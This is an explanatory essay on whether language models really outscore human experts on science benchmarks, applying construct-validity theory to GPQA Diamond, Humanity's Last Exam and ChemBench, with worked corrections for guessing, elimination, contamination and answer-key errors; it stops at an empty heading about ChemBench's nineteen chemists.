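# Do AI models really outscore scientific experts? Test design and the size of the gap

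## What it means to say that a model beats the experts

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with official answers and a scoring rule. Some science benchmarks also include scores from human scientists or doctors who took the same test. Since 2024, models have often scored higher than these experts, and many reports have said that AI now outperforms experts in chemistry, neuroscience, medicine and other fields. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each, is a well-known source of such reports.

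These results are usually called "superhuman". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) says this ordinarily means that the model's accuracy is above the average human accuracy on the same questions. Whether that is a modest or a remarkable achievement depends on who the humans were, which the term doesn't specify.

### From a score to a claim

In a made-up but typical case, a model scores 80% on 100 four-option chemistry questions, a panel of chemists scores 65%, and someone concludes that the model knows more chemistry than chemists do. The headline gap is the reported difference before any correction, which here is 15 points. The expert baseline is the chemists' 65%, which means little without knowing how they were tested.

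Those two percentages support the conclusion only if several things are true. The questions have to represent chemistry, or at least the part of it that the claim mentions. The test-takers have to be experts in what the questions cover, which a PhD in chemistry does not guarantee. The test conditions have to be comparable. If the chemists had ninety seconds a question and no reference books, while the model could write out pages of working, part of the gap comes from the set-up. The scoring has to reward knowledge rather than some easier way of picking the right letter. And the result has to generalise, because the claim is about more than these 100 questions.

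Outsiders often cannot check the conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for the chemistry and biology tests in AI developers' model reports, lists what a report should state about a human baseline: the number of people, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, the resources they could use, and the reason for any summary figure other than the mean. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard's full list of evaluation details. The developers gave many of the details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

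Broader claims about a model need more evidence. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates the measurement (a score), the evaluation (what the score means in its setting) and the claim that someone builds on it. Suppose a model does well on multiple-choice questions in graduate biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim is that it answers questions of that type accurately, which requires evidence only that the questions cover those subjects well and that the result holds on new questions. A wider claim is that it answers graduate science questions in general, which requires evidence that multiple-choice scores predict success on other kinds of question. An even wider claim is that the model has a general ability to reason, and the score alone provides very little support for that. The claim that a model "knows more than the experts" falls somewhere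 between the narrowest and widest of these, and people who make it rarely specify how broadly they mean it.

### Construct validity

The theory for judging such inferences comes from psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, started from the difficulty of checking a test when there is no outside measure to compare it with. An employer who uses a block-handling test to pick workers can check the scores against how well people later do the job, an outside measure called a criterion. Nobody can check an anxiety test this way, because anxiety is a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate and can observe only through its effects.

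Cronbach and Meehl proposed spelling out the theory around the construct, a "nomological network" of lawlike links from the construct to other constructs and to observable things, and then checking whether scores behave as the network predicts. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, so ambition looks like a poor explanation. They concluded that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score of 80% can therefore be good evidence for one claim about a model and bad evidence for another.

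Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, named the ways a test can go wrong, and his terms are still in use. A test can be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation). It can also measure things unrelated to the construct. Irrelevant easiness raises scores when the format gives clues or the material is already familiar, as when a sight-reading test happens to use a piece the musician has practised. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when slow readers do worse on a chemistry test because of their reading speed. Messick regarded irrelevant difficulty that affects some groups or individuals more than others as a major source of bias. Most problems in comparisons of models with experts involve irrelevant easiness for one side or irrelevant difficulty for the other.

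Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what construct validity requires. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts. Cronbach and Meehl's network account defines a construct by its links to other things. Messick's account, which Michael Kane later refined, concerns whether evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires the attribute to exist in the test-taker and cause the score. Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and because Messick's account offers little help in defining "reasoning". But Messick's account is mostly sufficient for comparisons with experts, since the issue is nearly always whether two particular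 scores support a particular claim. Construct validity here therefore means the degree to which a test score supports the claim someone makes from it.

A more radical objection is that the comparison fails from the start. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, rest it on a condition called measurement invariance. Write X for the answers to a test, ξ for the trait behind them and g for the group a test-taker belongs to. The condition is

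F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of the answers. In words: once the level of the trait is fixed, group membership makes no further difference to the answers. A model and a chemist who know equally much chemistry should have the same chance on every question. If they do not, the same score means different things for each. Sühr and colleagues point out that test designers calibrate human tests on human populations and that nobody can assume the condition holds for models.

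They are right that nobody should assume it. Their conclusion is strongest for personality and intelligence tests, where the score has no meaning apart from the trait. A chemistry question has a right answer no matter who answers it, and Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an imperfect measurement can still support a narrower claim. The objection is still a good reason to find out where a test treats models and experts differently, and by how much.

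### What benchmark authors report

Benchmark papers seldom provide what this kind of inquiry needs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. The study began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model (GPT-4o mini) then screened them against three inclusion criteria, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers filled in a questionnaire on what each benchmark claimed to measure, how it did so, and what its authors concluded.

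| What the article contained | Share of the 445 |
| --- | --- |
| A definition of the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Some evidence or argument for construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Some of these shares include weak evidence. The 53.4% includes articles that only suggested their design was closer to what users want. The 31.2% is mostly benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves (119 of them). Only 23 articles compared benchmark results with results from a real setting. These comparisons are the closest thing in the review to criterion evidence, which is evidence that test scores predict success at the real task the test represents.

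Bean and colleagues also found that 38.2% of benchmarks drew on human exams or other existing sources, and that 27.0% relied at least partly on material chosen for convenience. Scores on such benchmarks may not generalise, for reasons that are easy to miss. For example, the writers of a calculator-free exam choose numbers that keep the sums simple, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

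The review has its own limits. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks published in specialised journals or released by industry labs without peer review, and these include many of the tests that compare models with working scientists. Still, five in six of the articles it covered from the field's leading venues gave no error bars or statistical tests.

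### Seven ways a comparison can go wrong

Elimination is reaching the right option by ruling out wrong ones, without being able to produce the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option with the question removed. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, it was right 39% of the time, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, whose makers used a language model to write extra wrong options for a total of ten, it was right 41% of the time, where chance is 10%. These results are evidence that the options contain clues to the answer, but weaker evidence that models use those clues in an ordinary test, because the same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without the special training.

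The remedy is to hide the options and collect a free-form answer, which a second model compares with the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues checked this method, called answer matching, on competition mathematics, where software can verify answers exactly. Matching agreed with the verified result almost perfectly (0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26 and mostly erred by giving credit that the free-form answer did not earn. However, many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, and filtering them out removed more than half of the questions in the benchmarks the team converted. And if the experts took the test with the options in view, hiding them from the model corrects only the model's score, because experts can also find answers by elimination.

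Poor field match means that experts received questions outside their own specialties. Suppose chemists score 80% inside their specialty and 50% outside it, and half the questions fall outside. Their average is 65%, the same as the baseline in the example. If the model scores 80% everywhere, it has no lead over specialists answering questions in their own specialty. This is a flaw if the claim is that the model knows more about catalysis than people who work on catalysis, but not if the claim is that it knows more chemistry than any one chemist.

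Limits on time and effort lower human scores for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A chemist who is short of time and paid a flat fee might be guessing by question 80. Salaudeen and colleagues note that time limits may add irrelevant difficulty for human test-takers when their scores are compared with a model's. A model's score can also fall if testers cap the length of its working or withhold tools that the humans had.

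A small panel makes the expert baseline uncertain, and recruiting friends and colleagues can also make it unrepresentative.

Errors in the answer key limit how well a score measures knowledge. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, someone who knows every answer scores about 90%. This share of correct official answers is the answer-key ceiling. A score above it reflects agreement with the key's mistakes rather than more knowledge, perhaps because the model has seen the key or shares a common misconception with the question-writer. Below the ceiling, errors in the key tend to lower the higher score more. With 10% of the official answers wrong, solvers who would score 80% and 65% on a correct key get 72% and 58.5%, and the gap falls from 15 points to 13.5.

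Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues think it likely even where developers act in good faith. They add that wide use of a benchmark can have a similar effect without any leak, because developers keep the techniques that happen to suit it. Cronbach and Meehl discussed a similar problem with coaching. If coaching raises test scores and leaves schoolwork unchanged, the test is a poor measure of ability. Contamination can raise a score by less than people expect. Suppose the model has memorised 20 of the 100 questions and gets all of them right. To reach 80%, it must have answered 60 of the other 80 correctly, so it scored 75% on the questions it hadn't memorised. Contamination would explain the whole 15-point gap only if the model had memorised about 43 of the questions.

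A subtler problem is recall. Even when a question is new, its answer may be in a published protocol or paper, and the model can reproduce it where the test-maker wanted reasoning. Experts recall answers too, but recall is a serious flaw in a test used to support claims about reasoning or laboratory judgement, though not claims about knowledge. It probably favours models, which have been trained on far more published text than any person could read.

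### Correcting both sides

Sceptics tend to collect the flaws that flatter models and enthusiasts the ones that flatter people. A single rule covers both. Let M and H be the scores of the model and the humans, and let b_M and b_H be the points that a flaw adds to each (negative if it takes points away). Then

corrected gap = (M − b_M) − (H − b_H) = headline gap − (b_M − b_H).

A flaw in a test changes the gap between the model and the experts only if it shifts their scores by different amounts. A critic who disputes a headline about the gap therefore needs to show that the flaw has this effect, as well as that it exists.

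Guessing is the simplest case to work through. A solver who knows 40% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%. The standard repair is the chance-corrected score,

(score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate),

which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect result. Here it gives (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40, which is correct. Now let the same solver rule out two of the four options on every question they do not know. The score becomes 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 70%, and the chance-corrected score becomes 0.60. The correction removes blind guessing and leaves elimination in, so it credits this solver with half as much knowledge again as they have.

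Applied to the example, chance correction turns 80% and 65% into 73% and 53%. The gap grows from 15 points to 20. This surprises people who expect every correction to shrink the model's lead, but guessing helps whoever knows less, because they have more questions left to guess on. Elimination can push the result either way, depending on who can do it:

| Who can rule out two options | Model knows | Experts know | Gap |
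| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 73% | 53% | 20 points |
| Both | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Only the model | 60% | 53% | 7 points |
| Only the experts | 73% | 30% | 43 points |

The same two scores fit all four rows. For the gap to disappear while the experts guess blindly, the model would have to get 57% of the questions it does not know right. Narrowing four options to two and then guessing would get it only 50%. It could reach 57% on a badly written test, but that is a lot to assume without evidence.

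Several test flaws work against models. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a structured output format, which can itself cause a model to fail. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically shifted scores, and Sühr and colleagues add that scores are also sensitive to the order of the answer options. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies a distinction from cognitive science between competence (the knowledge a system has) and performance (how it does on a given occasion). A model's error caused by formatting is a failure of performance, as is a chemist's error caused by tiredness.

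*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* observes that researchers have thought critically and at length about how to score machines, but very little about how the humans were selected and scored. The paper's main concern is that researchers tend to measure machines against an inflated picture of human competence. In expert comparisons, this neglect can also have the opposite effect, because a baseline from hurried people working outside their field makes experts look worse than they are.

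### How many experts, and which

Suppose the 65% came from 12 chemists whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of their mean is 10 / √12 ≈ 2.9 points, and the 95% interval is about ±6 points, or roughly 59% to 71%. The model's 80% is above this range. With three chemists and the same spread, the interval would be about ±25 points, too wide to show whether the model outscored the average chemist. Increasing the number of chemists from 12 to 48 halves the uncertainty to about ±3 points.

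This interval covers only the chance variation in which chemists took part. It assumes they resemble a random sample of the profession, so it doesn't account for bias in how they were chosen. The choice of questions adds uncertainty too. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ±8 points. Some of that error cancels when the model and the chemists answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

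A model can also be compared with the best expert instead of the average one. If the 12 chemists' scores follow a bell curve, the best score should be about 16 points above the mean, or 81%. The model in the example therefore beats the average chemist by 15 points but roughly ties with the best one. A benchmark report that gives only the mean doesn't show whether any human can match the model. The top scorer was probably a bit lucky, though. On 100 questions, luck alone produces a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, and after adjusting for it, we would expect the same chemist to get about 78% on a new set. A report that picks out its best human after the test therefore slightly overstates that person's ability.

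Another baseline is a pooled panel, which combines the answers of several experts. If each expert is right on 65% of two-option questions and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 72% of the time with three experts and 85% with eleven. Real experts tend to miss the same hard questions, so the true gain is smaller, but a panel that can send each question to the member who works on that topic may do better than any vote. The right baseline depends on the claim. The mean expert score is enough for someone deciding whether to ask a model or the chemist down the corridor. Testing whether a model has gone beyond what the profession knows requires the pooled panel, and a model that takes a majority vote over many of its own attempts should also be compared with the panel.

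## GPQA Diamond: graduate science questions with four options

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and seven colleagues released it in November 2023. They wanted questions that a specialist could answer but a clever outsider could not, even with a search engine. GPT-4 scored 39% at the time. GPQA Diamond is a selection of 198 questions from the test. The best models of 2026 score about 96% on it, and people usually compare that with an expert score of 65% or 70%. The two expert scores come from different people answering different sets of questions.

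### How the team built the test

A specialist wrote each question, with four options and an explanation of the answer. A second specialist in the same domain tried to answer it and gave comments, and the writer could then revise it. A third specialist tried the revised version, but the writer didn't revise it again, so any faults the third specialist noticed stayed in. Three skilled non-experts with web access also attempted each question. They were offered large bonuses for correct answers and spent over 35 minutes per question on average, but got only 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

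The project cost about $120,000. In a rough cost estimate, Rein allowed half an hour for writing each question and 15 minutes for each expert's attempt. If those times are about right, the experts spent less than half as long on each question as the non-experts did. Rein has also said that people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and don't want extra paid work, so the panel probably included few leading specialists in any topic.

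One Diamond question appears in full on two evaluators' public pages, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* and Inspect Evals' *GPQA*. It gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which energy difference would let us tell the two levels apart. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A physicist would apply the uncertainty principle: short-lived states have uncertain energies, here by a bit under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, so only 10⁻⁴ is large enough. But a person or a model can also find the answer by elimination, without the calculation. Larger differences are easier to see, so if a smaller option worked, every larger one would too, and the question would have several right answers. The answer therefore has to be the largest option.

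Diamond is the part of GPQA in which the team had the most confidence. A question qualified only if no more than one of the three non-experts answered it correctly. Both expert validators (the specialists who checked it) also had to answer correctly, unless one did and the other had clearly made a mistake.

### Four human scores

| Score | Who took the test | Which questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
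| 65% | The expert validators | Everything the team collected |
| 74% | The same validators, with credit for slips they admitted | Everything the team collected |
| 81.3% | The same validators | Diamond |
| 69.7% | Experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 | Diamond |

The 74% comes from reading the validators' comments. They disagreed with the question writer 35% of the time, and in a quarter of those cases they explained how they had gone wrong. Counting those answers as correct adds about 9 points. The team wanted to estimate how many questions have a defensible answer, and the figure is sensible for that purpose. It is a poor expert baseline because it includes an allowance for careless mistakes that models don't get.

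The 81.3% comes from the original paper and covers the same 198 questions that models answer, but it is inflated because the team used these validators' answers to choose the questions. Suppose experts answer half of a question pool correctly 90% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, so that they average 65%. If we keep only the questions that two particular experts both got right, those two score 100%, while a third expert of the same ability would score 82%. The rise from 65% to 82% is real, because the selection favours questions that experts find easier. The other 18 points appear only because the two experts are scored on questions selected for their own correct answers.

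Diamond's rule is a little looser because it allows questions that one validator got wrong. At least one validator still had to answer each question correctly, so their average could not have been below 50%, whatever they knew. If the 81.3% averages both validators' answers, then both were right on about 63% of the questions and only one was right on the other 37%. The rule also lowers the non-experts' scores. They could not have averaged above a third on Diamond, because the team removed every question that at least two of the three answered correctly.

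The experts whom OpenAI recruited had no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, reported that this was the first model to outscore them on Diamond. A news report that Human Progress reposted gives the experts' score as just under 70%. If they were about as able as the original validators, the selection of questions accounts for roughly 12 of the 16 points between 65% and 81.3%.

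People often mix these figures up. Inspect Evals gives 65% at the top of its page and 69.7% further down, and credits the second figure to the GPQA paper. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, gives 65% as PhD experts' score on Diamond, but that is their score on the unselected questions. For a model that scores 96.3%, the headline gap is 31 points with the 65% baseline, 27 with 69.7% and 15 with 81.3%.

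The 69.7% is the best of the four, but it has very little documentation. OpenAI's announcement describes the group only as experts with PhDs. It doesn't say how many there were, how long they had, what they could look up, or whether chemists answered the chemistry questions, all of which should be reported under the STREAM standard. The score equals 138 correct answers out of 198, which would be consistent with one expert answer per question. If so, the margin of error from the questions alone is about ±6 points, and the choice of experts adds further uncertainty.

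### How far ahead the models are

In September 2024, o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question and 78.0% by majority vote over 64 attempts. It led the experts by about 8 points, but the model's score and the experts' score each had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the lead was suggestive but not decisive.

o1's scores also varied by subject. OpenAI reported 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. These percentages fit a split of 86 physics, 19 biology and 93 chemistry questions. With so few biology questions, the biology score has a margin of error of about ±20 points. In chemistry, which is nearly half the test, o1 scored below the experts' overall average. Chemists may well have found those questions harder too, but without the experts' scores by subject, we can't tell whether o1 outscored them.

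The best models now outscore OpenAI's experts by 27 points, a gap too large to be explained by the sampling of questions. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, the same model at a different setting second with 96.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 95.3%. The test has 198 questions, so each is worth half a point and the order of these three means very little. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have bunched near the top, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

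Whether a weaker model outscores the experts still depends on which group of experts it is compared with. The archived Vals AI table has 138 entries, some of them the same model at different settings. Of these, 96 score above the 69.7% expert baseline and 65 score above the 81.3% one, so the choice of baseline changes the answer for 31 entries.

Test conditions affect models' scores too. Inspect Evals recorded 65.2% for GPT-5.1 in December 2025, running the whole test in about two minutes. Vals AI reports 86.6% for the same model, with an average of 85 seconds per question. The first score is probably lower because the model had little or no time to reason before answering. GPT-5.1 scored 4 points below OpenAI's experts in the quick run and 17 points above them in the slower one. The experts' conditions could easily matter as much, but nobody has published them.

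Developers do not seem to inflate their scores much. Epoch AI, a research group, ran Diamond itself on eight leading models and found no statistically significant difference from the published scores for any of them. Six of the published scores were higher than Epoch's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could miss a small exaggeration, but not one large enough to affect a 27-point gap.

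### Taking the options away

Correcting for chance widens the gap, for the reason given earlier. The model's score falls from 96.3% to 95%, while the experts' falls from 69.7% to 60%. But the correction accounts only for blind guessing. Measuring how much the options help in other ways requires asking the questions without them.

Chandak and colleagues did this for Diamond in 2025. They gave four models all 198 questions without options, and two members of the team graded the 792 free-form answers against the official ones, using web searches and calculators. The graders also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one right answer. The energy-level question, for example, has no single right answer without its options, because any sufficiently large difference would do. The team kept the 126 questions that both graders accepted.

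Grading by hand is slow, so the team switched to answer matching, in which a model compares each response with the official answer and does not have to solve the problem. A match must contain at least as much information as the official answer, so "Labrador" would match the official answer "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers must agree to within 1%. On Diamond, the better grading models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. A model that judged responses without seeing the official answer did worse, mostly because it accepted wrong answers.

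The team used this method to score 17 models on the 126 questions, with and without options. Without the options, scores fell by over 20 points and the best model reached 60%. The rankings also changed (Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply, for example), so one model's fall in score doesn't reliably predict another's.

Some of this loss comes from guessing. A model that can produce 60% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest would score 70% with options. The best model must have scored above 80%, so it picked the right option more than half the time on questions it could not answer unaided. The study found that the options help partly by exposing wrong answers. Models usually begin by working out an answer as if there were no options. If the result isn't on the list, they try again or check the options one at a time.

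Having options to choose from doesn't always lead models to the right answer. In an MMLU-Pro question about a gas that doubles its volume reversibly, the official answer is a total entropy change of zero, because the changes in the gas and its surroundings cancel out. A model calculated 2.88 J/K for the gas alone and, since that was not among the ten options, chose the nearest one, 3.2 J/K.

Experts can use the list in the same way. One GPQA validator, after getting a quantum computing question wrong, commented that a solver could have found the answer by checking which options satisfied two standard conditions. The experts scored 69.7% with the options available, so comparing that with the models' 60% without options doesn't show that models trail experts. If the experts guessed blindly whenever they were stuck, they could produce about 60% of the answers without the options. If they could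 always narrow the choice to two, the figure would be about 40%. Chandak and colleagues gave the free-form questions only to models, so the gap without options is unknown, and even the 2025 models may have been level with the experts or ahead of them.

The models in that study are also old. GPT-6 Astra misses about seven of the 198 questions. Suppose that without options it could answer only 69.7% of them correctly, the same as the experts' score with options. It would then have to pick the right option on 88% of the remaining questions, which seems unlikely given that the best model of 2025 did so on a little over half. A free-form test of current models would check this directly, but only a free-form test of experts would give the corrected gap.

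### What a model can do with the options alone

The options alone could also give away the answer, as they sometimes did on MMLU and MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues tested a small model without the questions. They trained the model on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another. It was right 83% of the time on TruthfulQA v2, which gives two options per question. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images and gives ten options, it scored 51% without seeing the image or the question. A clue can be as crude as a missing unit. In the entropy question, the right option, "0", is the only one of the ten without one.

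GPQA took explicit steps to avoid such clues. SuperGPQA, a much larger test that other researchers built in GPQA's style with the help of language models, fared worse. The small model got 34% of its questions right from the options alone, where chance is 10%. High options-only scores tend to come from benchmarks where a model wrote some of the wrong options. Specialists wrote GPQA's wrong options, which is a reason to trust it more than its imitators.

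However, a model that gets the answer from the options alone is not always cheating. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four options: a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might work out that the missing question is probably about recycling and choose the can because it is recyclable, which takes roughly the knowledge the question was meant to test. To separate the two cases, the team had three strong models answer from the options and then guess the question. It counted a shortcut only when the majority answer was right and the guessed question did not match the real one. GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. A judge that never reported a shortcut would have agreed 64% of the time.

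Balepur and colleagues audited twelve benchmarks, including SuperGPQA but not GPQA itself. Models tended to score higher on questions that appear word for word online, and lower on questions with several writing errors, such as unclear wording or more than one right answer. A badly made test can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. Attempts to fix a test can also introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro's extra options made the test harder, but some were implausible and others were correct.

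Contamination is a more serious worry for GPQA. The test has been public for three years, and at least one of its questions is on evaluators' websites. A model that would otherwise match OpenAI's experts would need to have memorised about 88% of Diamond to produce the whole gap, which is possible with only 198 questions. But scores rose over three years, through 77% for o1, about 85% for GPT-5 and 92% for GPT-5.2, across models from many companies. If leaked answers were the main cause, we would expect a sudden jump when they got into the training data. This is evidence against wholesale memorisation, but not against partial memorisation. A new set of questions made in the same way would be a much better test.

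### The answer-key ceiling

Some of GPQA's official answers are probably wrong. When critics found a faulty physics question, Rein replied that they should expect to find more. Experts agreed with the question writers 74% of the time, after discounting the experts' own slips, so as many as 26% of the questions in the full collection might have no single correct answer.

Rein argues that such errors limit a test without ruining it. If models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to give the answers marked correct on the faulty ones, scores up to 74% on the full collection measure knowledge and reasoning as intended. Above that level, higher scores increasingly reflect an ability to predict question writers' mistakes.

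This prediction is possible because many mistakes follow a pattern. The question critics attacked was about Kraus operators, which describe how noise changes a quantum state. It attributed the operators to the state instead of the process acting on it, and it had a wrong coefficient. A physicist told Rein that he could still identify the intended answer because only one option had the right general form. A strong model can identify intended answers in the same way.

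For Diamond, Rein puts the ceiling somewhere between 74% and 100%, and guesses that it is near the top of that range. The uncertainty comes from validators who agreed with a wrong official answer. A rough calculation can start from the worst case, in which 26% of the collected questions are faulty, and keep only the questions that both validators answered "correctly". If validators choose a wrong official answer only by chance, one time in four, both would do so on 1 in 16 of the faulty questions, while both would be right on about 62% of the sound ones. Faulty questions would then make up 3% of the selection, and the ceiling would be about 97%. If validators instead share the writers' misconceptions and agree with a wrong answer half the time, faulty questions would make up 15% of the selection and the ceiling would be 85%.

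A score of 96.3% is just under the first of these ceilings and well above the second. If the first is right, the model has answered practically every sound question, and the test has nothing left to measure. If the second is right, at least 11 points of the model's score come from matching wrong answers in the key, but it still answered at least 81% of the questions correctly. If the experts matched wrong answers half the time, as the validators did, about 7.5 of their 69.7 points would come from such matches, leaving about 62%. Errors in the key could therefore cut the model's lead from 27 points to about 19, but they could not remove it.

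### Humanity's Last Exam: what happens without agreement between experts

Comparison with a newer test shows how much GPQA gains from its validators. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions. Contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models, and only questions the models failed could go forward. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees.

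FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It then used AI analysis and a team of experts in both fields to check the official answers and their explanations. For 29% of the text-only questions (±3.7 points), it found peer-reviewed evidence that directly contradicted the official answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to fully verify its accuracy. FutureHouse blamed the incentives behind the exam and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

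A test that rewards contributors for questions models fail can accumulate errors, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong whenever the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer. All 3,500 would pass the filter, and they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. The example is crude, since many attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but it shows that a small error rate among contributors can become a large one in the finished test if reviewers don't catch the errors. GPQA's use of non-experts creates a milder form of the same problem, because non-experts also tend to miss questions whose official answers are wrong. But GPQA also had specialists attempt every question, and a question entered Diamond only if at least one of them reached the official answer.

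Scale AI responded with its own check, which put the error rate at 18%. It said the figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, a rule it considered close to FutureHouse's method. The two audits therefore differ more in how much disagreement they require to call an answer wrong than in their assessments of the questions. A paper that contradicts an official answer can itself be wrong. Together, the audits imply an answer-key ceiling of roughly 71% to 82% for this part of the exam, far lower than Diamond's is likely to be.

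### What survives for GPQA

On hard multiple-choice questions in physics and chemistry, the best current models do much better than the PhD experts OpenAI recruited. Plausible errors in the answer key would not reverse this result. Removing the answer options might narrow or widen the lead. The biggest weakness in the comparison is that the only usable human baseline comes from a single group of experts, whose number and working conditions are unknown. They might have scored considerably higher with more time, questions closer to their fields, or reference books.

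No result on Diamond can show that a model knows more than the profession as a whole. Each question's writer believed they knew the answer, and at least one other specialist reached the same one, so a panel that could send every question to the right person would score close to 100%, while a single expert has to answer without that help. Rein points out that even specialists in the same subfield can know quite different things, and much of the models' advantage on Diamond may come from knowing things that are spread across many specialists.

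OpenAI's 2024 claim was narrower than many of the headlines since. When o1 beat the company's experts on Diamond, OpenAI said the model was better at some problems a trained scientist should be able to solve, and warned that this did not make it better than such a scientist overall. Models now lead by a much larger margin than o1 did, but still on the same kind of problem.

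## ChemBench: nineteen chemists and the whole of chemistry

OpenAI published almost nothing about the experts behind its GPQA baseline. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues published more about the experts they tested for ChemBench, a much broader test of chemistry. Their 2025 paper, *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, compared language models with 19 chemists and found that the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist. Kevin Jablonka, who led the project at the University of Jena in Germany, wrote in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that the models are "literally 'superhuman' on these chemistry tests".

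### The questions

ChemBench has 2,788 questions, on subjects from general and organic chemistry to toxicology. The team put together 1,039 of them by hand, many from university exams and question banks, and generated the other 1,749 partly by program from chemical databases. At least two scientists reviewed each question, besides the one who submitted it. About 91% are multiple choice. (Inspect Evals' *ChemBench* has 2,786 questions, because it leaves out two duplicates.)

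A thousand of the questions show two molecules and ask which is the better starting point in a search for a drug. The official answer is a medicinal chemist's preference rather than an established fact. Models often did no better than guessing on these questions. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (Acharya, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a best overall score of 64% on the full set, for o1. If o1 only guessed on the preference questions, it got about 72% of the others right.

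The chemists answered a subset of 236 questions that excluded the preference questions. The team kept every question it had labelled advanced, meaning that an expert would need several minutes or even hours to answer it. It then added at most three questions from each combination of topic and skill. The subset is therefore harder than the full set and gives more weight to topics with few questions.

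Mirza and colleagues show the overall scores in a bar chart but do not state the percentages in the text. No score can exceed 100%, so "almost twice" means that the best chemist got at most a little over half the questions right. If o1-preview did about as well on the subset as o1 did on the full set, it scored roughly 64% and the best chemist roughly 35%. These figures are only a guide, but they help in judging how much each flaw matters.

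### Who the nineteen were

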